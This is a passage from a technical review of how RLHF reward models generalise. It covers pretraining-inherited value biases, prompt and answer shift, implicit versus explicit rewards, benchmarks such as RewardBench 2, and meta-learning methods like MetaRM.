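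They also compared versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model from different stages of its training. The reward model that started from the raw text predictor scored 72.9 on RewardBench, while one that started from a version already trained on demonstrations scored 84.2. Accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 64.7% to 84.9%, although the reward models had trained on the same votes. Starting from versions with further alignment training lowered performance by 3% to 5%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise reports that specific abilities from a language model's later training seem to carry over to the reward model.

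The random seed used in pretraining can change a reward model's judgments. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same small language model five times from scratch, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new votes about Reddit summaries, with an average of 69.3% and a standard deviation of 0.7 for models with 770 million parameters.

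When each reward model had to choose the best of 16 answers, however, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must have been near ties, which are common among 16 answers. But reward models from a different pretraining run also scored the chosen answer clearly lower than models from the same run did. The votes had left much of the scoring undetermined, and that part depended on the pretraining run.

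### Freedom or love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for meaningful differences between reward models, as opposed to the arbitrary ones that a random seed produces. They gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks every token, so the researchers didn't have to guess which answers might be interesting.

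In an earlier study, Christian and other researchers applied this to two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured variations of "Freedom".

The 2026 study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It also used a dictionary in which psychologists had grouped words into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "capability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "friends" and "love"). When asked about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

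The effect was medium-sized and relative, since the ten top answers from a Llama reward model still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). For Gemma, the averages were 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models by asking them the same questions and recording the probability of each word. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. This was true both before and after instruction training, so the bias was present before any reward model training.

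They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The formula for the optimal policy answers this when solved for the reward. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_2$ the trained one, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

Any two language models define an implicit reward in this way, but meaningless tokens dominate the raw scores. If one model gives such a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, the log ratio is 13.8, although neither model is likely to produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the score in this example to about 0.000007. With this weighting, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting symbol. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and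 Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Do more votes remove the bias?

The ten public reward models differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and used the same comparisons and training settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

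The amount of data mattered more than its source. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, it took about 100,000 to remove most of the difference between the reward models that started from Llama and Gemma. But a reward model that started from Qwen favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from Llama's after the largest run.

HelpSteer2 has only about 7,000 comparisons, so a reward model trained on it alone would probably keep a bias like this one.

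This evidence is limited because one-word answers are an unusual way to use an assistant, although the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. The experiments also measure reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a policy trained on them.

### Judgments that no comparison settles

It is not yet clear why a preference for "Freedom" survives training on thousands of votes about other things. Pretraining does not produce a reward, because developers add the layer that outputs the score afterwards. The researchers say that explaining how the preference is inherited will require further work on the networks' internals, but a toy model shows one way it could happen.

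Voters usually prefer answers that fit the question, and a language model usually gives such answers a higher probability. A reward model can therefore fit many votes by giving higher scores to answers that were likely under its starting network. Suppose that this adds $0.5\log p(y\mid x)$ to the score, where $p$ is the starting network's probability. Suppose also that Llama gives "Freedom" four times the probability of "Love", that Gemma does the reverse, and that no vote concerns either word. The reward gap in favour of "Freedom" is then $0.5\log 4 = 0.69$ for the Llama reward model and $-0.69$ for the Gemma one. Because of their starting networks alone, the first predicts that two thirds of people would choose "Freedom", and the second predicts that two thirds would choose "Love".

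When the comparison data doesn't cover a case, a reward model still gives an ordinary-looking score, based partly on what its base model learned from text, rather than a neutral score or a warning that it lacks evidence. This is often what a developer wants, and both GRAM's transfer to summaries and the jump in safety accuracy depend on it. But the same mechanism also shapes scores on questions of value, where there may be no correct answer to check against. An accuracy benchmark can't distinguish useful transfer from inherited values, and all ten reward models in the study were among the leading entries on RewardBench.

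The KL penalty does not help much either, because the reference model has also inherited values. If the policy and the reward model come from the same family, as they often do, the reward and the penalty may favour the same values. Because one reward model scores responses to every kind of request, a slight preference for independence over relationships could affect career advice, short stories and letters of condolence.

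The most direct remedy would be to collect votes on the question at issue, but a developer has to know which questions to ask. Christian and colleagues tested the agency and communion scale most closely, and there could be many other scales to ask about.

Preserving what the network learned in pretraining may also have a drawback. Askell and colleagues and the GRAM team both improved generalisation by training the network to produce text as well as to judge it. Generalizable Reward Models use a related technique, a penalty that preserves the network's ability to write. In the GRAM experiments, this kind of penalty raised the standard 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's from 72.8% to 71.2%. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions of Generalizable Reward Models, even after training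 on more than 630,000 comparisons. They suspect that the penalty preserves the base model's values along with its language skills, but they have not tested the penalty's effect separately.

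## Measuring what fails: new prompts against new answers

A reward model may be given an unfamiliar prompt, an unfamiliar answer or both. Several teams have changed one and kept the other fixed to find out which reduces performance more. In most of these tests, new answers reduced it more than new prompts did. But most of the new prompts were for familiar tasks, and reward models did much worse when the task itself changed.

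### Translating one side at a time

LeVine and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They took a public reward model trained on OpenAI's summary votes and translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They kept the votes the same, since translation should not change which summary is better.

LeVine and colleagues measured calibration as well as accuracy. A reward model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a score of zero means perfect calibration.

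| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the posts lowered it by 2.0. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell only slightly, from $72.3 + 14.5 = 86.8\%$ on the English summaries to $65.7 + 20.0 = 85.7\%$ on the translated ones.

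The researchers also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When they corrupted a few words of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they corrupted most of the words, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries, though by then it is unclear whether the original votes still apply. So the model's confidence was most misleading on answers that differed only a little from its training data, and policy training produces answers like that all the time.

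Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. This is probably because both answers share a prompt, so any effect a strange prompt has on both scores cancels when the model compares them, whereas a strange answer changes only its own score.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar input from the two scores alone, using $-\log(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$. Given one familiar and one shifted example, this measure ranked them correctly 73% of the time for translated summaries and 63% for translated posts, compared with 50% for guessing. It may be weak partly because adding an amount $c$ to both scores changes it by $-c$, and training on comparisons does not determine $c$ for any prompt.

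The experiment tested one small reward model on one task. A summary of a French post should still be short and accurate, so the results are weak evidence about prompts that call for a different standard.

### The reward inside a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on comparisons, and the trained policy then carries an implicit reward like the one that separated Llama from Gemma. The same language model, votes and Bradley–Terry loss can therefore give two kinds of reward:

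$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u,\, h(x,y)\rangle, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The explicit reward is the usual linear layer $u$ on the internal representation $h$. The implicit reward is high if training has made the answer more probable. Developers who use DPO get the implicit reward without training a separate reward model and can use it to label new answers, so it matters whether it generalises as well as the explicit reward.

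In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained both types on one dataset at a time and tested them on five others, using three base models. On new examples from the training dataset, the two types were about equal, with the explicit type ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit type was ahead in more than 90% of runs, by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

Changing the dataset lowered accuracy more than the choice of reward model did. Averaged over the nine combinations of base model and training dataset, the explicit reward models fell from 76.6% on data from their training dataset to 66.3% on the other datasets. Part of that drop may be because some datasets are harder to predict. The next table avoids this problem by comparing explicit reward models with 2 billion parameters on the same test sets. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgments on a wide range of prompts,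 Arena contains Chatbot Arena users' votes, and HH contains Anthropic's votes on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

The reward model trained on GPT-4's judgments, from UltraFeedback, predicted Arena votes as well as the one trained on Arena votes. UltraFeedback is about fifteen times larger than the Arena dataset, which must have helped. But neither model did much better than chance on HH. Both were trained on general chat, while many HH votes favour the less harmful answer, so they probably did poorly because HH answers were judged by a different standard.

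All of these datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each shift separately. To test response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers, and asked GPT-4 to judge them. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had judged. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both cases.

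The explicit reward model also produced a better policy than the implicit one when each labelled new answers for two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

### Why a paraphrase can lose

Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause of this gap in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They first considered the plausible explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

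They prove that training can make a model score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$, this factor is about 2.7. A correct answer's probability could rise from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion, and the answer would score above every wrong one, but the model would still practically never write it.

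An experiment supported this by testing whether reward models could recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, although the implicit model could not generate a single valid route.

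The real difference, on their account, is how a vote spreads to other answers. In an explicit reward model, a vote spreads through the internal representations, as in the earlier example of summaries and headlines. These largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer benefits too. In an implicit reward model, the exact tokens matter as well. For each token $a$ in a new answer and each token $b$ in the preferred one, the similarity between the two contexts gets multiplied by

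$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

Here $p$ is the model's next-token prediction at $b$'s position, and $q$ is its prediction at $a$'s position. The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that at both places the model gives "certainly" and "absolutely" a probability of 0.5 each, and that the preferred answer used "certainly". If the new answer also uses "certainly", then $\rho = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and the vote pushes its reward up. If it uses "absolutely", then $\rho = 0 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = -0.5$, and the same vote pushes its reward down. This happens even though the two words mean the same thing, because raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

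Razin and colleagues prove the strongest version of this for a simplified case, in which every training answer is a single token and the internal representations stay fixed. Each token then has its own weight vector. Training on a comparison in which "yes" beats "no" changes only the vectors for those two words. The vectors for "sure" and "nope" stay the same, and their implicit rewards can shift only by the same amount, so accuracy at choosing between them stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model uses a single weight vector for all answers, so it can rank "sure" above "nope" if the network represents "sure" much as it represents "yes".

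The prediction held up in a controlled test, even though real answers are longer and real training changes the representations. The prompts asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. Four answers agreed and four disagreed, and in training the agreeing answers always won. Both types of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even after new prompts. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit reward models got 100% right and the implicit ones about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrase.

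This test separates the effect of new prompts from the effect of new answers more cleanly than any other. New prompts did no harm, but every prompt asked for the same thing.

The researchers also checked two smaller differences between the types, and neither accounted for the gap. An implicit reward uses the representations of all the tokens in the answer, and it subtracts the reference model's log probability. A generative reward model, which scores an answer by the probability it gives to the word "Yes" when asked whether the answer is good, behaved much like the explicit type.

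### From chat to mathematics and back

Razin and colleagues then used ordinary datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback and tested on new UltraFeedback examples, the same examples with the answers paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and comparisons about mathematics and code. They repeated the experiment by training on RewardMATH, a collection of right and wrong solutions to maths problems. This time they used another set of maths comparisons to test a change of wording, and chat and code to test a change of domain.

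| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another set of maths comparisons | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models lost almost 9 points when the wording or language of the chat answers changed but the meaning stayed the same.

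In the third row, surprisingly, the implicit reward models did better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, and better than they themselves had done on chat. A shift alone can't make a model more accurate. The maths and code pairs are probably easier, since one answer is right and the other is wrong, so the difference between two rows can't be read as the effect of a shift alone. The comparison within the row is still fair, but Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models did better.

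Other evidence suggests the opposite. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning comparisons with the explicit reward and 71.7% with the implicit one. When they trained on Arena instead, the implicit reward did better (73.6% against 62.0%). Which type does better in a new domain seems to depend on the data and the base model, and I would not expect a general rule drawn from such mixed results to hold.

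The last row matters most for a reward model that has to judge every kind of task. After training to near-perfect accuracy on mathematics, both types scored at about chance on chat and code. In Wang and colleagues' WorldPM results, by contrast, training on votes from StackExchange's mathematics site transferred well to general requests. StackExchange voters reward clear explanations and attention to the question as well as correctness, and those qualities matter in other tasks too. RewardMATH's labels depend only on whether a solution is right. Transfer probably depends more on the standard of judgment than on the subject.

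### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

New prompts often do little harm, and one possible reason is that the reward model hardly uses them. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that nearly every comparison in a dataset has its own pair of answers. A network can therefore lower its loss by learning which answers win, without connecting them to the prompts.

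They tested this on a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, using two datasets from its training. They replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and recomputed the reward gap between the two answers. The gaps still centred on their original values.

Mao and colleagues then split the gap between two answers into a part that depends only on the answers and a part that needs the prompt:

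$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) = \Delta r_{\text{prompt}}(x,y_1,y_2) + \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2).$$

The prompt-free part, $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$, is chosen so that $\sigma(\Delta r - \Delta r_{\text{free}})$ averages one half over the prompts that could have led to these two answers. The remainder, $\Delta r - \Delta r_{\text{free}}$, then favours neither answer overall.

When two answers could both have come from either of two prompts with equal probability, reward gaps of 3 for one prompt and −1 for the other give a prompt-free gap of 1, because the remainders, +2 and −2, balance out. Gaps of 3 and 2.8 give a prompt-free gap of 2.9, and the prompt contributes only 0.1 in either direction. Ideally, the long and short texts in the story-and-summary example would have a prompt-free gap of zero.

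The method samples prompts from the dataset, weights each by how likely a language model would be to give both answers to it, and finds the prompt-free gap by trial and error. The reward model trains first on comparisons with a small prompt-free gap, and the others are put back for later. This improved both the reward model's generalisation and the policies trained on it.

How much accuracy a reward model keeps without the prompt depends on the task. Mao and colleagues measured reward gaps, which do not translate directly into accuracy, but a model whose gaps barely change must rank most pairs the same way whatever the prompt. In mathematics, reward models keep much of their accuracy. When Xu and colleagues deleted the question, the models could still give the solution reasonable scores, and these generally changed less than when solution steps were deleted. But if the right choice between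 two answers reverses with the prompt, as in Zhou and Li's test of styles, a model that ignores the prompt can't beat 50%.

Swapping prompts at random can also make results hard to interpret. If the prompt asks for a cake recipe and both answers are essays on the French Revolution, both are useless, and it is unclear how far apart their rewards should be. A reward model that still scores the better essay higher has not made an obvious mistake. Tests are more informative when both answers fit the topic and the prompt determines which is better.

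Lu and colleagues measured the connection between prompt and answer another way, using a decoder that tries to reconstruct the prompt from the answer. They had a language model rewrite preferred answers in a different style, then checked which version the decoder linked more closely to the prompt. This was the original about 80% of the time, and up to 87.7% after the decoder was trained on extra rewritten answers. Adding those answers helped more than quadrupling the ordinary data did.

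### What the theory guarantees

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on how well policy training carries over to new prompts. A policy trained on $n$ prompts falls short of the best possible policy, across all prompts from the same source, by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts therefore halve the bound.

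The proof assumes that the true reward is linear, a weighted sum $\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$ of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ of the prompt $x$ and answer $y$. It also assumes that the policy trains on this true reward. The theorem therefore shows only that a policy trained on a correct reward can generalise from a limited number of prompts. It doesn't cover the errors of a reward model learned from comparisons, which are the main worry here.

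It also needs an assumption called feature coverage. Let $V$ be the average covariance of the features among the policy's answers to the training prompts. It records which features varied between answers to the same prompt. Coverage requires that the features of any prompt and answer, including new ones, split into

$$\phi(x,y) = V b + e,$$

where $b$ is some list of numbers and the leftover $e$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. In plain words, anything that matters for a new request must already have varied among the answers seen in training.

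A new task can easily break this. Suppose there are two features, vivid detail and a correct drug dose, and every training prompt asks for a frog story. The stories differ in vividness, but none mentions a dose. Li and colleagues show that training moves the policy's weights in the direction $V(\theta^* - \theta)$. The weight on vividness moves towards its true value, but the weight on the dose doesn't change, because the corresponding entries in $V$ are zero.

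If the true weight on a correct dose is 3, the best policy multiplies the odds of giving the correct dose by $e^3$, or about 20. The policy trained on frog stories leaves those odds unchanged. Another million frog stories would raise $n$ but not shrink the leftover, so the guarantee no longer applies. The Pong player that had never won a point had the same problem.

Real networks do not have such neatly separate features. If trivia questions taught a model to value factual accuracy in general, the model might also value accuracy about the drug dose. Whether it does has to be tested, because it can't be derived from the theorem.

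The bound is far from ordinary practice in other ways. When training updates the policy on one prompt at a time, the guarantee reaches $1/\sqrt{n}$ only after about $n^4$ steps, or close to $10^{18}$ steps for 30,000 prompts. The supporting experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 features.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers rewards that come from a fixed rule or test. Its bound adds two errors, one from training on only some of the possible prompts and one from sampling only a few answers to each. Like Li and colleagues' theorem, it applies to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so it gives no guarantee under prompt shift.

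### RewardBench 2

In most of the experiments so far, researchers controlled what the reward model had trained on. A public benchmark has to score models whose training data may be unknown, and if its prompts are already in circulation, a high score may reflect memory. *RewardBench 2*, released in June 2025, therefore takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The prompts were also checked against twenty widely used language model evaluations to ensure that none overlapped.

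For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The answers come from 20 language models, except for a few written by people. The table gives the best result in each domain among the leading models at release.

| Domain | What the reward model has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Reject answers that miss the request | 97.6 |
| Safety | Tell when an answer should refuse | 96.9 |
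| Ties | Rank all correct answers above all wrong ones, without strong favourites among the correct ones | 88.3 |
| Factuality | Reject answers with factual errors | 82.9 |
| Mathematics | Find the correct solution | 81.1 |
| Precise instructions | Check a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | 55.3 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, had the best overall average, at 77.2. Models that led the original RewardBench scored roughly 20 points lower on the new version.

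The two domains that depend most directly on the prompt have the highest and lowest scores in the table. Several models scored above 95 at rejecting off-topic answers, and a later model in the same series as the one Mao and colleagues tested scored 89.1. An off-topic answer can be well written, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would struggle to reject it. These models evidently notice what a prompt is about. They are much worse at applying an unusual condition that appears only in the prompt, and no dedicated reward model among the leading models got more than 45% of those cases right.

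These results are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer models have probably scored higher. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)*, an automatically compiled table, lists a score of 76.3 in January 2026 for CE-RM-4B, a reward model with only 4 billion parameters. The table covers too few models to show which model leads. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski were still using RewardBench 2 in October 2026, to check that they were running other teams' reward models correctly.

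The prompts were unseen when they were released, but anyone can now train on them. Most also come from everyday chatbot use, as do the prompts in many preference datasets. A high score is good evidence that a reward model can handle new prompts and answers from many different models, but those prompts may still involve familiar kinds of task.

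## Training reward models to adapt: new domains, shifting answers and new users

Razin and colleagues' reward models were almost perfectly accurate on mathematics but no better than chance on chat. Developers can't collect votes on every kind of task in advance, so several teams have tried to train reward models that adjust to a new task with little or no new data. They use meta-learning, which includes meta-reinforcement learning, to make adaptation part of the reward model's training.

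Depending on the project, a task can be a subject area, the answers that a policy currently writes, or a single person whose preferences the reward model has to learn.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Developers usually train a reward model to predict votes and hope that a policy trained on its scores will turn out well. In *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, Chen Jia puts the policy inside the reward model's training, so that the reward model has to produce scores from which a policy learns to agree with the votes. This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another:

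$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{P}_T}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_{\theta_T}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\theta_T}(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_T=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{E}_T}\Big[-e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The second line is the inner problem, in which the policy imitates $\mathcal{E}_T$, a collection of example answers from subject area $T$. Each answer counts in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores one point higher than another counts about 2.7 times as much. The first line is the outer problem, which uses votes $\mathcal{P}_T$ from the same area to check whether the adapted policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The reward model's weights $\phi$ appear only in the inner line, so a vote can change them only through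 the policy.

One update has four steps:

1. Draw a subject area and start from a policy that has already imitated its examples.
2. Take 50 to 200 small steps of weighted imitation.
3. Draw a vote from the same area and compute the outer loss for the resulting policy.
4. Work backwards through the imitation steps to find how the rewards affected that loss, and adjust the reward model to lower it.

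Suppose one prompt has two answers, A and B, and each appears once among the examples. Set $\beta$ and both learning rates to 1, and start both rewards at zero. In the inner step the two examples have equal weight, so the policy still writes each answer half the time. A vote for A then gives an outer loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Raising A's reward by a small amount $\epsilon$ would have raised the policy's log odds of writing A by $0.5\epsilon$, which would have lowered the loss by $0.25\epsilon$. The update therefore raises A's reward to 0.25 and, by the same reasoning, lowers B's to −0.25. If the inner step starts again from the same policy, the examples have weights of 1.28 and 0.78, so the policy writes A 56% of the time and the loss falls to 0.57.

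In real training, the votes and the examples contain different texts. With a single inner step, a vote on prompt $x'$ changes the reward of an example $(x,y)$ in proportion to

$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\Big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x),\; \nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x')-\log\pi(y_l\mid x')\big]\Big\rangle.$$

The inner product is positive when imitating the example makes the policy more likely to write the preferred answer. So a vote for a clear explanation of how bread rises would increase the reward for a clear explanation of how sauces thicken, if imitating one makes the policy more likely to write the other.

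At test time, the reward model stays fixed, and a new policy learns to imitate example answers from the new area, weighted by their reward. No one has to vote on the answers. The reward model scores only these examples, not the policy's own answers, so policy training doesn't cause response shift. But a developer with no good example answers from the new area couldn't use the method.

Jia tested this on 22 held-out areas with an 11-billion-parameter language model. Four were categories of Amazon reviews, where the policy had to continue a review in a positive tone. The other 18 were Reddit question-and-answer subjects, held out three at a time. On the Reddit subjects, GPT-4 chose the bilevel method's answer over the one Reddit users had preferred in 66.9% of comparisons, averaged over the six groups of three. The baseline closest to ordinary practice trained a reward model on the pooled votes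 from the same training subjects, then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. It averaged 60.3%, and imitation alone averaged 55.1%. The bilevel method beat the PPO baseline in all 18 subjects.

This doesn't show that the bilevel training caused the whole 6.6-point gain, because the two policies also learned differently. One imitated weighted examples, while the other wrote its own answers and received scores for them. The paper lacks a comparison in which a pooled reward model weights the same examples. Votes from the held-out areas may also have leaked into the choice of the final reward model, because Jia selected it by its accuracy on evaluation sets, and elsewhere in the paper the evaluation sets come from those areas.

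A bilevel objective can be used with a single task. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) applies this kind of objective to two simulated robots separately, with the reward in the outer problem and the policy in the inner one. For each robot, a program casts 500 votes comparing clips of the policy's own behaviour. Changing the reward therefore changes which clips are compared, and the outer objective accounts for this. Christiano and colleagues' system had the same loop between reward and behaviour, but they handled it by collecting new votes rather than including it in the objective.

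### Answers that move away from the votes

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) address response shift in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. They sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts at different points in policy training, and found that the reward model's scores for the two answers grew closer as training went on. Their method, MetaRM, tries to restore the differences in score without new votes.

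For each prompt, the current policy writes five answers. The spread of their scores is measured by

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r(x,s_i)-r(x,s_j)|\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of answers and $s_i$ is one of them. Let $L$ be the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the original comparisons. Each update to the reward model's weights $\theta$ then has two parts:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta').$$

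The inner update moves the weights temporarily so that the new answers get more widely spaced scores. The outer update computes the Bradley–Terry gradient at those temporary weights and applies it to the original ones. To see the purpose, expand the loss for a small inner step:

$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta).$$

The second term is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, which means that a step that fits the old votes better also spreads out the scores of the new answers. The method therefore favours whatever in the old votes helps separate the new answers. After each round of policy training, the new policy generates more answers, and the reward model trains again on the same votes.

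People compared the policy from each round with a model that had only imitated demonstrations. Each cell gives wins and losses on 100 prompts, and the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | | | 69–19 |

The early gains are large. Each late decline is small enough to be chance on 100 prompts, but results judged by GPT-4 also peaked in the same rounds, so the declines are probably real. In *MetaRM* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the reward kept rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, so the score did not reveal the decline. Developers still need people or another model to decide when to stop training.

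The best round beat a policy trained with ordinary PPO 58–18 on harmlessness, 67–5 on helpfulness and 54–27 on summaries. Some of this lead may come from the extra rounds of policy training.

To test unseen distributions, Dou and colleagues took prompts from two other datasets and had the policy answer them, again without votes. The resulting policy beat ordinary PPO 39–18 on helpfulness and 40–26 on harmlessness. The first result is fairly convincing, but a gap as large as the second would appear about one time in ten even if the two policies were equally good.

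It's less clear that the reward model became a better judge. Its accuracy on held-back votes from the original dataset hardly changed. For the new answers, the paper reports how far apart the scores were, but that doesn't show whether they were in the right order. If the reward model wrongly scores a rambling answer 0.1 above a precise one, increasing $J$ widens the gap in favour of the rambling answer. The original votes can prevent this only if they cover the kind of difference that exists between the two answers.

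The shrinking score differences may also have been partly correct, because policy training makes a model's answers more alike, and nearly identical answers should get nearly identical scores. On a combined index, the similarity of harmlessness answers rose from 0.07 for the imitation model to 0.47 after ordinary PPO.

### A learned addition to the reward

Yunpeng Chu's *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping* method, MeRLa, leaves the existing reward model alone and adds a second, much smaller network:

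$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + 0.3\,\Phi(x,y).$$

The addition $\Phi$ has fewer than a million parameters. It takes the internal representations of a frozen language model as input and trains on comparisons from 64 auxiliary tasks, mainly with the Bradley–Terry loss on the sum $\hat r$. It then stays fixed while the policy trains.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bilevel problem, with an inner loop that trains a policy on each task, but its algorithm has no such loop. The algorithm sums the loss over all 64 tasks and updates one network, with no adaptation at test time. This is ordinary training on pooled comparisons with two extra penalties.

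With the same 8-billion-parameter policy and training algorithm, the addition raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8%. AlpacaEval 2.0 tests instruction following, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. More auxiliary tasks helped up to about 64, after which the benefit levelled off. If anything, this supports plain training on varied tasks.

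Chu also argues that the addition can't change which policy is best, but this argument is flawed. It relies on a classic result about reward shaping, in which each state of a game has a potential $\varphi$ and the player receives the change in potential as extra reward at every move. Without discounting, the extra rewards over a whole game add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If every finished game has the same potential, this total is the same however the player plays, so the best strategy doesn't change.

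For a language model, the final state is the finished answer, and the total addition is $\varphi(x,y) - \varphi(x)$. If $\varphi(x,y)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, the addition is a constant $c(x)$ for that prompt. It cancels from every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry loss cannot train it. If $\varphi(x,y)$ differs between answers, the addition changes which answers the policy should prefer.

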